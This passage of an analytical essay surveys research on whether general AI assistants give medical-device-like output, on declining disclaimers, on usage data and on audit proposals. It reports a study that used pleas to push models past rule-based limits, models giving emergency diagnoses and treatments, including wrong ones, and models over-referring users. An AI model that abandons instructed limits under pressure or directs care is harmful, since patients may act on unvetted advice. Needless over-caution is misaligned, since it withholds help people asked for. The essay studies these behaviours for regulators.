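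Supporters can reply that a bad therapist does damage that a patient may not recognize, which is why states license therapists, and that Illinois doesn't restrict peer support or self-help materials. But the Illinois act has no exception for software that works, so even if a large trial showed that a company's chatbot treats depression as well as a therapist does, the company still couldn't offer that treatment without a therapist. FDA review at least gives such a company a standard to meet. Vermont's exception for approved studies partly addresses the problem by letting researchers collect the evidence, but it doesn't specify what happens if the evidence is good.

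Function bans also restrict speech more than title bans do. A false license number is easy to prohibit, but a function ban can also cover advice about panic attacks that may be true and useful. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death, Judge Conway declined in May 2025 to dismiss the claims on free speech grounds. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* explains that she did not decide whether the chatbot's output was protected, although some summaries call the ruling a rejection of the First Amendment defense.

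Conway also treated Character.AI as a product, not a service, for product liability purposes. That helps people who sue over a defective design, but it may be less helpful to a licensing board, whose case depends on arguing that the company provided a medical service.

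## Experiments on device-like output and disclaimers

A regulator can learn a lot about an assistant by asking it medical questions and reading the answers. Researchers have done this on a growing scale since 2024. Some check whether the answers would count as a device function, and others count how many include a disclaimer. The best-known study of each kind tested models that companies have since replaced, so its percentages are out of date, but its design is still useful.

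### Can instructions keep a model within FDA's criteria?

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 through their chat interfaces. They began each conversation by telling the model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, that FDA had not authorized it, and that it therefore had to follow two rules based on FDA's criteria: it could only support a health care professional, and could not replace or direct that professional's judgment. They also told it that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment would break the rules, especially in an emergency. In a second version of the test, they also gave the model 48 examples of device and non-device software, copied from FDA's guidance.

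Each model then received three requests. The first asked for routine preventive advice about a hypothetical patient. The second described an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose, depending on the medical specialty). The third was a short plea for help, meant to get the model to drop its rules. The researchers ran every scenario five times because a model can answer the same question differently, and they scored the answers by hand. Each percentage below is based on 25 answers, five from each of the five specialties.

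| Share of final answers that were device-like | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Emergency, after the plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

GPT-4 gave a specific diagnosis or treatment in every emergency. The 48 examples did not change either model's overall rate. In three of the four comparisons, the models gave fewer device-like answers after the plea than after the plain request.

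The zeros for Llama-3 in preventive care are based only on its final text. With the rules alone, it began to give device-like advice in one of five family medicine runs and three of five psychiatry runs, but the interface then replaced the text with an apology. A user watching the screen could have read the advice before it disappeared.

The emergency results are good evidence that written instructions are a weak control. A company that tells its model not to diagnose anyone can't assume that the model won't. The results don't show how often a general assistant gives device-like answers by default, because the researchers told both models that they were clinical tools. They also don't show that OpenAI or Meta wanted such answers.

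The researchers seem to have become more careful about the models' legal status. Their preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), said the models provided decision support "in violation of FDA's requirements." The published version calls the output "device-like" and defines that by what the output is useful for, whether or not anyone intended or permitted the use. This description is better because output alone doesn't determine a product's legal status.

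Some device-like answers recommended things any bystander should do, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. Others recommended steps that made sense only for a trained clinician, such as giving intravenous antibiotics for sepsis. FDA's 2026 policy on single recommendations probably would not cover the naloxone answer, even if naloxone is the only appropriate drug, because the software must still meet the other criteria and there is no time for independent review during an overdose.

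Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That is hard to accept for Llama-3, because their table shows it suggesting aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither. The error doesn't affect the main result, because recommending the wrong treatment is still device-like output.

### The decline in disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, studied whether models still warn users that a model is not a medical professional. They collected 500 questions that patients type into search engines, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health, and test results. They also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photos of skin conditions, each with a simple question such as "What does my mammogram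 mean?"

Between late February and mid-April 2025, the researchers sent every item three times to models from OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic, and sent the text questions to DeepSeek's models too. They used the application programming interface (API), which lets developers' software send requests to a model. To find disclaimers, they reviewed the responses manually and ran an automatic search for phrases like "I am an AI" and "I am not qualified to give medical advice."

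Models released in 2022 included a disclaimer in 26.3% of their answers to text questions. The share was 12.4% for models released in 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. All the models were tested within the same few weeks. The decline is probably real, but the trend line rests on four yearly averages, and the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models released in the same year also differed widely. Among those from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%.

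Averaged across all models, disclaimers were most common for symptoms and treatment (14.1%) and mental health (12.6%). They were rarer for test results (5.2%) and emergencies (4.8%), and rarest for medication safety (2.5%), even though a mistake about a drug can cause harm within hours.

Sharma and colleagues report that the share of image responses with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The first figure roughly matches their results for individual models. GPT-4 Turbo gave disclaimers for 34% of mammograms, 26.3% of chest X-rays and 11.8% of skin images. The second figure is puzzling, because a plain average of the results for four later models is about 10%. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers for any type of image, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only for 3.1% of skin images, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26% of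 skin images. An average of 10% would still be a large drop, but disclaimers on images had become rare or absent only in the models from the other three companies, not in Google's.

The researchers also found that models that diagnosed images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, and they worry that users will trust such models too much. Newer models tend to be more accurate, though, so a general change in training over those years could explain both trends.

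### How the definition changes the rate

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, because such advice doesn't describe the model's own limits. An answer such as "this could be a blood clot, so go to the emergency room now" therefore counted as having no disclaimer. This is a sensible choice for studying an assistant's declared role, but it means the 0.97% figure excludes answers that only told people to seek care, and the other 99% almost certainly include some of these.

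Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, instead put disclaimers and referrals on one five-point scale, from no caution at all to urgent advice to get medical help. They scored each answer by the strongest statement in it. Four models answered 227 real patient questions in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the user should consult a professional.

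Both studies tested Grok 3. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in its answers to medical questions, while Reis and colleagues found that 89% of its answers included advice to see a professional, in many cases urgently. Both findings can be correct, because an answer can recommend seeing a doctor without disclosing that Grok 3 isn't one.

Three of the four models Reis and colleagues tested also seem too cautious. They usually told users to see a professional even for the 77 questions that human raters judged suitable for self-care or a delayed appointment.

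Disclaimer rates can differ widely even between studies that define disclaimers similarly. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o included an explicit disclaimer in 96.9% of answers about children's hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues found that the November 2024 version of GPT-4o gave none for mammograms. The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, Gemini 1.5 gave a disclaimer or a referral in 77.3% of answers about Kawasaki disease (an inflammation of the blood vessels in children) under one style of prompt and 20% under another. A disclaimer rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the questions asked and how the study defined a disclaimer.

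### Disclaimers and direction are separate measurements

Weissman and colleagues measured what an answer does, and Sharma and colleagues measured what the model writes about itself. Neither result can be worked out from the other. These invented replies to a person asking about long-acting insulin show the four combinations:

| | Stays general | Directs care |
|---|---|---|
| **With a disclaimer** | "I'm not a doctor. Clinicians usually adjust this insulin over several days." | "I'm not a doctor, but with those readings you should go up to 24 units tonight." |
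| **Without a disclaimer** | "Clinicians usually adjust this insulin over several days." | "With those readings, go up to 24 units tonight." |

Both replies in the right-hand column are device-like, but an evaluator who only counted disclaimers would score them differently. That evaluator would also mark down the bottom-left reply, which might come from a leaflet and needs no disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medically related output. This would move answers from the bottom row to the top without changing how many are in the right-hand column.

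The two rates alone are not enough to fill in the table. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers direct care and 10 carry a disclaimer. Anywhere from none to all 10 of the disclaimers could be on answers that direct care. Evaluators have to score each answer for both features and publish the four counts.

Disclaimers might still be useful if models attached them to the most dangerous answers, but one small study gives little evidence that they do. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, it found almost no correlation between how often answers to a case carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

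### What newer models do

The largest recent test, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), covers both kinds of statement. The researchers sent mental health questions to 41 models from eight developers. They wrote 19 cases of conditions such as depression, insomnia and bulimia, each in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. One of five questions followed each case, asking what the model would recommend in general or whether it would recommend any medication, therapy, procedure or app. They ran every combination three times and used another AI model to code the 35,055 answers.

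Overall, 85% of the answers advised consulting a professional, but only 11% carried a disclaimer that the model was an AI, not a doctor or not qualified. (The first figure may be somewhat high. In a sample that people also coded, they found such advice in 74% of answers and the AI coder in 85%.) The rates for answers to people describing themselves show how far the two can diverge:

| Model | Carries a disclaimer | Advises seeing a professional |
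|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2% | 99% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 91% | 99% |

These results only partly fit a steady decline in disclaimers. Just over half of the models gave disclaimers in fewer than 2% of answers, which fits what Sharma and colleagues saw in 2025. But Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across model generations, and xAI's models now give disclaimers often. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them in 80.7% of its mental health answers in Sharma and colleagues' study, but in at most 24% of its answers to any of the three groups here. The two studies used different questions, and the gap again shows that a single rate is a poor summary of a model's behavior.

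On average, each answer named about 14 treatments or other resources, and the models recommended most of them. How directive the suggestions were depended on who seemed to be asking. When models mentioned lisdexamfetamine, the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder, they gave a dose in 70 of 240 mentions to clinicians but only 4 of 265 to patients and caregivers. They told patients and caregivers much more often than clinicians that someone would have to prescribe it.

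The models withheld doses from the people least able to check them, which is some evidence that training can limit a treatment function. But this limit is fragile because anyone can write like a clinician. The models may also have responded to writing style as much as to role, since the clinician versions used clipped medical shorthand and named the diagnosis, while the patient versions had spelling mistakes and often described symptoms.

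Answers to the clinician versions, which gave doses most often, also had the fewest disclaimers, 6% against 14% for the other two. Disclaimers were most common, at 21%, when the question asked for medication. Sharma and colleagues found them least often on medication questions, but their questions were about drug safety and interactions, while the ones here asked the model to recommend a drug for a particular person.

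Flathers and colleagues deliberately used no answer key, because experts often disagree about mental health treatment. Where experts agree, researchers can also check whether a chatbot pushes people too firmly toward one treatment. In *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, reviewers found safety concerns in 6 of 40 answers from ChatGPT, 8 from Claude, 17 from Copilot and 25 from Gemini. Of the 25 Gemini answers, 21 steered the user too strongly toward clear aligners. Most of the 17 Copilot answers failed to refer the user for an examination that the experts thought necessary.

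### Custom medical chatbots

OpenAI also lets people publish customized versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs, in an online store. Its policies restrict medical advice, but in *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) found 6,233 medical GPTs in the store in January 2026. They tested 1,500 of them, the 1,000 most used and 500 less popular ones.

The researchers reported that 49.8% of the chatbots broke OpenAI's policies. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro score each chatbot's name, description and suggested opening questions for signs of misuse, which included scams and privacy violations as well as health consultations. Because the scores weren't based on the chatbots' answers, the figure isn't the share that gave forbidden medical advice. The policy was also vague about whether a disclaimer made medical advice acceptable, so the researchers had to interpret it to write scoring rules.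 Human reviewers agreed with the scores about 90% of the time.

In a more direct test of output from the same study, the researchers asked every chatbot a diagnostic question from a medical exam dataset five times. They identified only five of the 1,500 that refused because they could not provide medical advice. The policy seems to have had almost no effect on whether these chatbots attempted a diagnosis. But a chatbot might reasonably treat an exam question as study practice rather than a sick person's request for help.

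A chatbot's name and description can also be evidence of intent, which output tests alone can't provide. Someone who publishes a chatbot called "Instant Diagnosis AI," one of the researchers' examples, has stated a medical purpose. A general assistant that gives an insulin dose in a thousand test runs has shown stable behavior, but the tests don't show that anyone at the company intended it.

### The model and the product can answer differently

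Sharma, Reis, Flathers and their colleagues all used the API, while most people use an app or website. The company may add instructions, tools, filters and memories of earlier chats to these that outsiders can't fully reproduce.

Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, measured how much this matters for OpenAI's models. They took 50 patient questions from an online medical service and asked each one three times through the API and three times in ChatGPT. In August 2026 they repeated the GPT-5.3 test in ChatGPT's health section. Eight questions were about another person's health and did not activate that section, so the results from it cover only the other 42.

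| Share of answers with a self-limiting statement | API | ChatGPT | ChatGPT's health section |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 10% | 6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 24.7% | Not tested |

Pu and colleagues used a very narrow definition, counting only sentences in which the model limited its own role with the words "I can't" or "I cannot." "I'm not a doctor" would not qualify. The numbers are therefore useful for comparing the columns, but not for comparing with other studies. The clearest difference is for GPT-5.4, where an API test would have greatly overstated how often ChatGPT users saw such a statement. For GPT-5.3, the gap between the API and standard ChatGPT could be due to chance, and the evidence that the health section had a lower rate is modest.

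If that lower rate holds up, it is awkward for OpenAI, which has said that its health product is not for diagnosis or treatment. The model was least likely to mention a limit in the section OpenAI built for health questions. In that section, the model also asked users for more information in 91.3% of answers, compared with 54% through the API. Such questions can make the next answer safer, but they also make it more specific to the user, as a doctor's questions do before a diagnosis.

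The medical content differed less. Pu and colleagues compared the diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals in each pair of answers. For GPT-5.4, pairs from the same channel shared about 62% of these items on average, compared with about 59% for pairs from different channels. The levels of care named in the answers, such as self-care or an emergency department, also did not clearly differ between channels. API tests may therefore be a better guide to what an assistant recommends than to the warnings around it. However, this evidence comes from single exchanges with one company's models. Chat history and connected records, which were absent, could widen the gap between channels.

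### Do users act on disclaimers?

Counting disclaimers matters more if they change what people do, and there is much less research on that. A disclaimer can only work if the user sees it. Gregory reported in the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google gave too little prominence to warnings that the medical advice in AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries above its search results, might be wrong. A program that searches text for disclaimers would score a faint line at the bottom of the page the same as a bold one at the top.

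In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) tested whether a disclaimer affects what people decide to do with medical advice from voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. They gave participants medical problems already known to produce potentially harmful recommendations. To a random subset of the assistants' responses, they added a message telling the participant not to act on the advice without first talking to a physician. They then asked participants what they would do.

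This design isolates the effect of the message, but results from voice assistants would not transfer easily to today's chatbots, which can hold long conversations and explain their advice persuasively. The message also told people what to do, whereas "I'm an AI, not a doctor" leaves them to draw their own conclusion. Finally, what participants say they would do about an assigned problem may differ from what they would do if they were in pain and the clinic was closed.

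An updated version of this experiment would help regulators as well as designers. FDA gave no figures when it told WHOOP that the company's disclaimers did not work. Researchers could show people with diabetes the same insulin advice from an assistant, randomly include or omit "I'm not a doctor", and ask what dose they would take. If the two groups chose the same doses, a company would have trouble arguing that the disclaimer keeps people from using its assistant for treatment.

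## What usage data can show

Experiments show how an assistant answers questions that researchers choose. A regulator needs records of actual use to learn how often people ask such questions and what they do with the answers. Each of the five main kinds of record is incomplete.

| Source | What goes in | What comes out | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's logs | Chats on one company's service | Counts by topic, time and device | The company chooses the categories and what to publish |
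| Privacy-preserving summaries | Short machine-written descriptions of those chats | Similar counts, without staff reading the chats | A summary may omit the important detail, such as a dose |
| Donated chats | Full histories from volunteers | Questions, answers and facts about the user | Volunteers differ from other users |
| Surveys | People's memories of what they did | Shares of people, with their reasons and later actions | Poor recall, and questions that people interpret differently |
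| Incident reports | Cases where someone noticed harm and blamed the assistant | Detailed stories | Nobody reports unnoticed harm or counts the harmless uses |

### Logs, summaries and donations

*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's general assistant from January 2026, excluding business and school accounts. Software removed names and other identifying details, a language model briefly summarized each chat, and a classifier sorted the chats into 12 categories. Clinical scientists checked the classifier against their own labels for a sample, but the report doesn't give the rate of agreement.

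This method protects users' privacy, but a summary such as "user asks about adjusting insulin" doesn't show whether Copilot named a dose. The classifier also labels ambiguous chats as general information. A question about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, gets that label whether the user is a student or a patient who has just started the drug. Costa-Gomes and colleagues therefore treat their estimate of the share of chats about personal health as a possible lower bound.

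Donated chats include the assistant's answers. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their complete chat histories. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health. An AI model labeled each message using Microsoft's categories, and each conversation got the most common label among its messages. One of the researchers labeled 100 messages without seeing the model's labels and chose the same label for 82% of them. All 100 came from chats that the software had picked out as health-related, so this check can't show how many health chats the software missed.

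Rules for selecting chats can exclude the cases a regulator most wants to see. *What's Up, Doc?* describes a 2025 analysis of public chat datasets that counted a conversation only if more than half of the user's messages fit its health categories. It would leave out a conversation in which someone sends twenty messages about recipes and then asks how much insulin to take.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the safety of the answers. It rated at least one answer as high-risk in 20.6% to 26.3% of health conversations, depending on the country. The rate was 40% to 48% for questions about conditions and care, compared with 8% to 12% for general information. When Gemini was also given what users had revealed in earlier chats, it re-rated as high-risk about a quarter of the conversations it had first rated low-risk. An insulin dose that looks reasonable on its own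 may be dangerous for someone who mentioned kidney disease a month earlier.

These ratings measure how dangerous the answers were, not whether the assistant did clinical work. When the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations, they marked a diagnosis as a problem only if it could cause significant harm, so their count would leave out a correct and useful diagnosis. Each conversation received the score of its worst answer, which gives longer conversations more chances to be rated high-risk. If people had longer conversations with newer models, this may partly explain why the high-risk rate rose with each main ChatGPT model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1.

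### What people ask for

A regulator judging whether an assistant is doing clinical work would want separate counts for general information, interpretation of someone's own results, triage, and treatment decisions. No published study divides use exactly this way, but three allow a rough comparison.

The approximate figures for Copilot come from multiplying each category's share by the share of each topic within it. For *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered a health chatbot to patients who had booked visits at a Chinese hospital and classified 1,192 of their messages. The last column comes from the Pew survey by Kikuchi and colleagues.

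| What people wanted | Copilot health chats | Hospital chatbot messages | US adults who ever do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 40.7% | No such category | No comparable question |
| Interpretation of their own results | About 1.4% | 3.1% | 20% |
| Help with symptoms, including triage | About 5% | 66.7% | 25% for causes, 15% for whether to see a doctor |
| Help with treatment | About 1.5% | 11.7% | 22% |

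Logs count chats and surveys count people, which is why the first and last columns look contradictory. Someone who once pasted in blood test results adds one chat to the logs but is still part of Pew's 20%, while someone who asks for a meal plan every day adds hundreds of chats. The hospital's patients had a reason to see a doctor, so they unsurprisingly asked mostly about symptoms.

The treatment row is the least satisfactory because in the Copilot data it covers any question about medications or supplements for a condition, from whether to take a pill with food to how many units of insulin to inject tonight. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) more usefully sorts requests by how much of the decision the user hands over. The AI may *inform* the user, *shape* a judgment or choice, or *act*. "How does long-acting insulin work?" would fall under *inform*, while "How many units tonight?"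 would probably fall under *shape*. This scheme still classifies the request rather than the answer, so it doesn't show whether the assistant refused.

Surveys disagree on how many people use AI for health. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. According to Dodds's *Over 40 million are using ChatGPT for health advice, report finds*, OpenAI's own report found that three in five had used AI for healthcare in just three months. Broader wording may explain much of the gap, but a regulator should prefer the independent poll. KFF also found that 41% of people who use AI for health had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes, to get explanations or advice. These uploads are better evidence than a general interest in health that people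 use AI to interpret their own medical information.

### Why a classifier overcounts rare uses

Every log study depends on a classifier that makes mistakes, and the mistakes matter most for rare uses. In a hypothetical example, a company runs a classifier on 20,000 chats to find those in which a user wants a diagnosis or treatment decision for a real person. It flags 600 (3%).

Two figures describe the classifier's accuracy. Its *sensitivity* is 0.90, so it flags 90% of the chats that really are clinical. Its *specificity* is 0.98, so it correctly leaves 98% of the other chats alone and wrongly flags 2%. If *p* is the true clinical share, the flagged share is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

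flagged share = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*p* = (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%

The top of the fraction subtracts the 2% that the classifier would flag even if no chat were clinical. The bottom is the difference between how often it flags clinical chats (90%) and other chats (2%). The 20,000 chats then divide as follows:

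| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 205 | 22 | 227 |
| Not clinical | 395 | 19,378 | 19,773 |
| Total | 600 | 19,400 | 20,000 |

About two-thirds of the flagged chats are false alarms. The classifier mislabels only a small fraction of non-clinical chats, but there are far more of those than clinical ones. For this classifier, the raw figure is too high when the true share is below about 17% and too low when it is above that. In a health section where 40% of chats were clinical, the classifier would flag about 37%.

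The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of specificity. If the true specificity were 0.97, the corrected share would be zero, and at 0.99 it would be 2.2%. If the company estimated specificity by checking 100 non-clinical chats and found two false alarms, that result would be compatible with a false alarm rate as low as 0.2% or well above 3%, so the true clinical share could be anywhere from zero to about 3%.

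A better method would be for clinicians to read all 600 flagged chats and count the real ones. The missed cases are harder to find, because a random sample of 1,000 unflagged chats would contain only about one. Nobody outside Microsoft can correct the small Copilot percentages above for classifier error, because the report doesn't give the classifier's sensitivity or specificity.

For the company in this example, the correction cuts the clinical share by almost two-thirds before anyone argues about the right denominator.

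### Doctors who use general assistants

Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, surveyed 1,005 British family doctors in January 2025. A quarter had used generative AI in their practice, up from 20% a year earlier, and 71% of those had used ChatGPT. Among the users, 27% had asked for possible diagnoses and 24% for treatment options. The 27% amounts to 67 doctors, or just under 7% of everyone surveyed. The sample came from a professional website and may not represent all British doctors. Only 5% had received training from an employer in using these tools.

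According to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 17% of US physicians used AI to help with diagnosis in early 2026, up from 12% in 2024. The share using it to summarize research and standards of care rose from 13% to 39%. But the survey doesn't separate general assistants from specialized products, some of which may be authorized devices, so these figures don't measure how many doctors ask ChatGPT clinical questions.

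Surveys of specialists address clinical use more directly, but they are small or narrow. In *Current practices and perceptions of ChatGPT in gynecologic oncology*, 17.1% of respondents had used ChatGPT to prepare for tumor boards (meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment) or help with clinical decisions. In *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, a 2026 survey in Luxembourg, 5 of 25 doctors had used language models for clinical decision support.

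Some doctors clearly use general assistants for clinical decisions, but probably only a minority do. None of these surveys recorded the assistant's answers, so they don't show whether the doctors received a list of options to consider or a single instruction.

### Asking and relying

A log normally ends with the assistant's reply, so it can show that someone asked for an insulin dose but not that they relied on the number they got.

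Surveys offer some evidence of reliance. KFF found that 42% of people who asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a professional, though many of them may have had nothing worth following up. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a late-2025 Gallup survey that asked about reliance more directly. The survey asked whether people had not seen a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of what they got from AI, and 14% of recent users said yes. The question's wording is published in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*.

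Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million US adults, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. If 14 million people are 14% of recent users, then 100 million adults are recent users. That is more than a third of all adults, but only 25% told Gallup they had *ever* used AI for health information. The 14% also depends on people knowing what they would have done without the AI, and it includes users of AI summaries in search engines.

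Diary studies track people over time. In one, *More than Decision Support* (2026), a woman asked two Chinese chatbots, Doubao and DeepSeek, about her inflamed ear. Both recommended an immediate examination, and she promptly went for one. But she might have seen a doctor about the inflammation anyway.

A randomized experiment deals with that problem by comparing similar people with and without the chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. Participants had to list the conditions they considered and choose a level of care, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, often a search engine.

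When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned one about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, partly because people left out important symptoms. Participants listed a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group, and chose the right level of care no more often than that group. So even when a transcript contains a diagnosis, the user may not have accepted it. The models date from 2024, and the participants were imagining an illness, so they had less reason to read carefully than people who were ill.

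Chen and colleagues randomly offered the chatbot to real patients before about half of 11,666 completed visits to the same group of doctors in June and July 2025. Patients used it before only 17% of the visits for which they had access. The share of visits with a prescription still fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Dividing these changes by the 17% usage rate gives a 27-point drop in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in tests among users, assuming that the offer made no difference to patients who ignored it.

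These changes matched the advice. The chatbot attached warnings to about 70% of its mentions of ordinary medications and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but it recommended tests without a warning 94.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this to guardrails that developers add to limit their liability. The experiment shows the slant in the advice and its effect, but it can't establish the developers' motive. The results also mean that an assistant can change someone's treatment by being cautious, without naming a drug.

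The chatbot's interface prominently displayed a reminder that it did not replace professional advice. Every user saw the reminder, so the experiment can't measure its effect, but it clearly didn't prevent the chatbot from influencing care. The hospital had encouraged patients to use this health chatbot, though, and a doctor still made the final decision. A general assistant might have less influence because no hospital recommends it, or more because no doctor makes the final decision.

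Reliance may also grow with use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalizing chatbots, participants followed slightly more of the advice over repeated sessions. A single-session study may therefore understate how much regular users rely on an assistant. None of these experiments followed people who adjusted their own medication at home, so they lack the evidence a regulator would need for the insulin question.

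### The incentive not to measure

A company's knowledge of a clinical use can help prove intent, so research on usage can become evidence against the company that paid for it, while a company that never studies usage can truthfully say it didn't know about the clinical use. Microsoft's report on Copilot states that the product is not meant to replace professional medical advice, but also finds that nearly one in five health chats concern personal symptoms, results or conditions, and a regulator could quote both statements.

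Companies publish usage figures, presumably because large numbers impress customers and policymakers, so any legal incentive not to measure probably affects what they count more than whether they count. A company gains from announcing how many people ask about health, but not from announcing how many got a dose from its assistant. OpenAI's headline figures and Microsoft's categories fit this pattern, since neither shows how often the assistant set a dose. Doses are also hard to classify from summaries, and companies have good reasons not to read people's medical chats, so the omission may be innocent. Nothing in these studies shows that a company avoided a measurement for legal reasons.

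Incident reports don't supply the missing data. If a general assistant is not a medical device, its maker doesn't have a device maker's duty to report problems to FDA. Doctors could report cases in which their patients were harmed, but they often don't know that a chatbot was involved. In the American Medical Association survey, 29% of physicians said that no patient had ever told them about using AI, while 30% thought that most of their patients were probably using it.

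One possible remedy is *protected reporting*, in which companies give a regulator detailed usage data and the regulator agrees not to use it as evidence of intent. Similarly, American pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish them. But a company could protect damaging facts by reporting them. FDA might learn that an assistant sets thousands of insulin doses a day and then be unable to use its best evidence. A narrower rule could protect the report but not the underlying chats, though companies would then have less reason to take part.

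With *outside audits*, the company no longer decides whether to measure. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella present chat donation as a prototype, comparing it to the mandatory monitoring of drugs after approval. Chat donation needs no access to the company's systems, so the company can't prevent it by refusing to collect data itself. But volunteers aren't typical users, and 15,555 health chats may include very few about insulin. Auditors with access to full logs could find many more, but users would have less privacy. If the company chose and paid those auditors, it could also steer them toward harmless questions. Companies would still have a reason to resist audits, because they would know the findings once an audit was published.

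*Mandatory sampling* would require every large company to draw a random sample of chats, apply the same definitions and publish corrected counts for a few risky functions, such as dosing and triage. No company would then be at a disadvantage for examining its chats more closely than its competitors do. Users might object to anyone reading their medical questions without asking them, even with names removed, and companies could design their assistants to fall just outside a fixed definition. A regulator would also need the legal power to demand the sample. FDA has such powers mainly over products that are already medical devices, so it might first have to prove that a general assistant is a device, which the data would help to show. Congress or a state legislature could avoid this problem by basing the duty on the number of users rather than on device status.

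## Building an evaluation that compares role and behavior

A regulator can test a company's product without access to the company's logs. The protocol below draws on the legal tests for what to look for, and on recent experiments for which methods work and which mislead. It is a proposal that no regulator has adopted, and no law sets the score that would make a general assistant a medical device.

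### From legal evidence to measurements

An evaluator can measure something related to each kind of evidence US law accepts about a maker's intent, but each kind of evidence also depends on facts that no behavioral test can provide.

| Legal evidence | What an evaluator can measure | What no behavioral test can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Whether the answers fit the company's published statements and the assistant's own | What the company meant by words like "diagnosis" |
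| Design | How often the product gives device-like output by default, and how easily users get past its limits | Why the company built it that way |
| Circumstances of distribution | Whether the product checks for a clinical license, suggests medical questions, or answers differently in a health section | Contracts with clinics, sales calls and training sessions |
| Known use | How often real users ask for a function and get it (this needs logs or donated chats) | What staff knew, when they learned it and what they decided |

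The right-hand column mostly covers what people at the company thought and did, which investigators learn from documents and testimony. In the sinus-device case, anyone could have shown by experiment that saline ran out of the balloon, but investigators needed Acclarent's project specification to show that the company had planned the device around a steroid.

Once an evaluator has tested the assistant and reported that it names insulin doses on request, the company can no longer say it was unaware of the function. The test doesn't show that any patient has asked for a dose, so the regulator would still want usage data.

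### Step 1: Write down the declared role

The evaluator first collects the company's terms, advertisements and on-screen notices, and turns them into rules that a grader can apply. A statement like "not for diagnosis or treatment" leaves borderline answers open to dispute, so the evaluator should write example answers on each side of the line before seeing any results, and invite the company to object to them.

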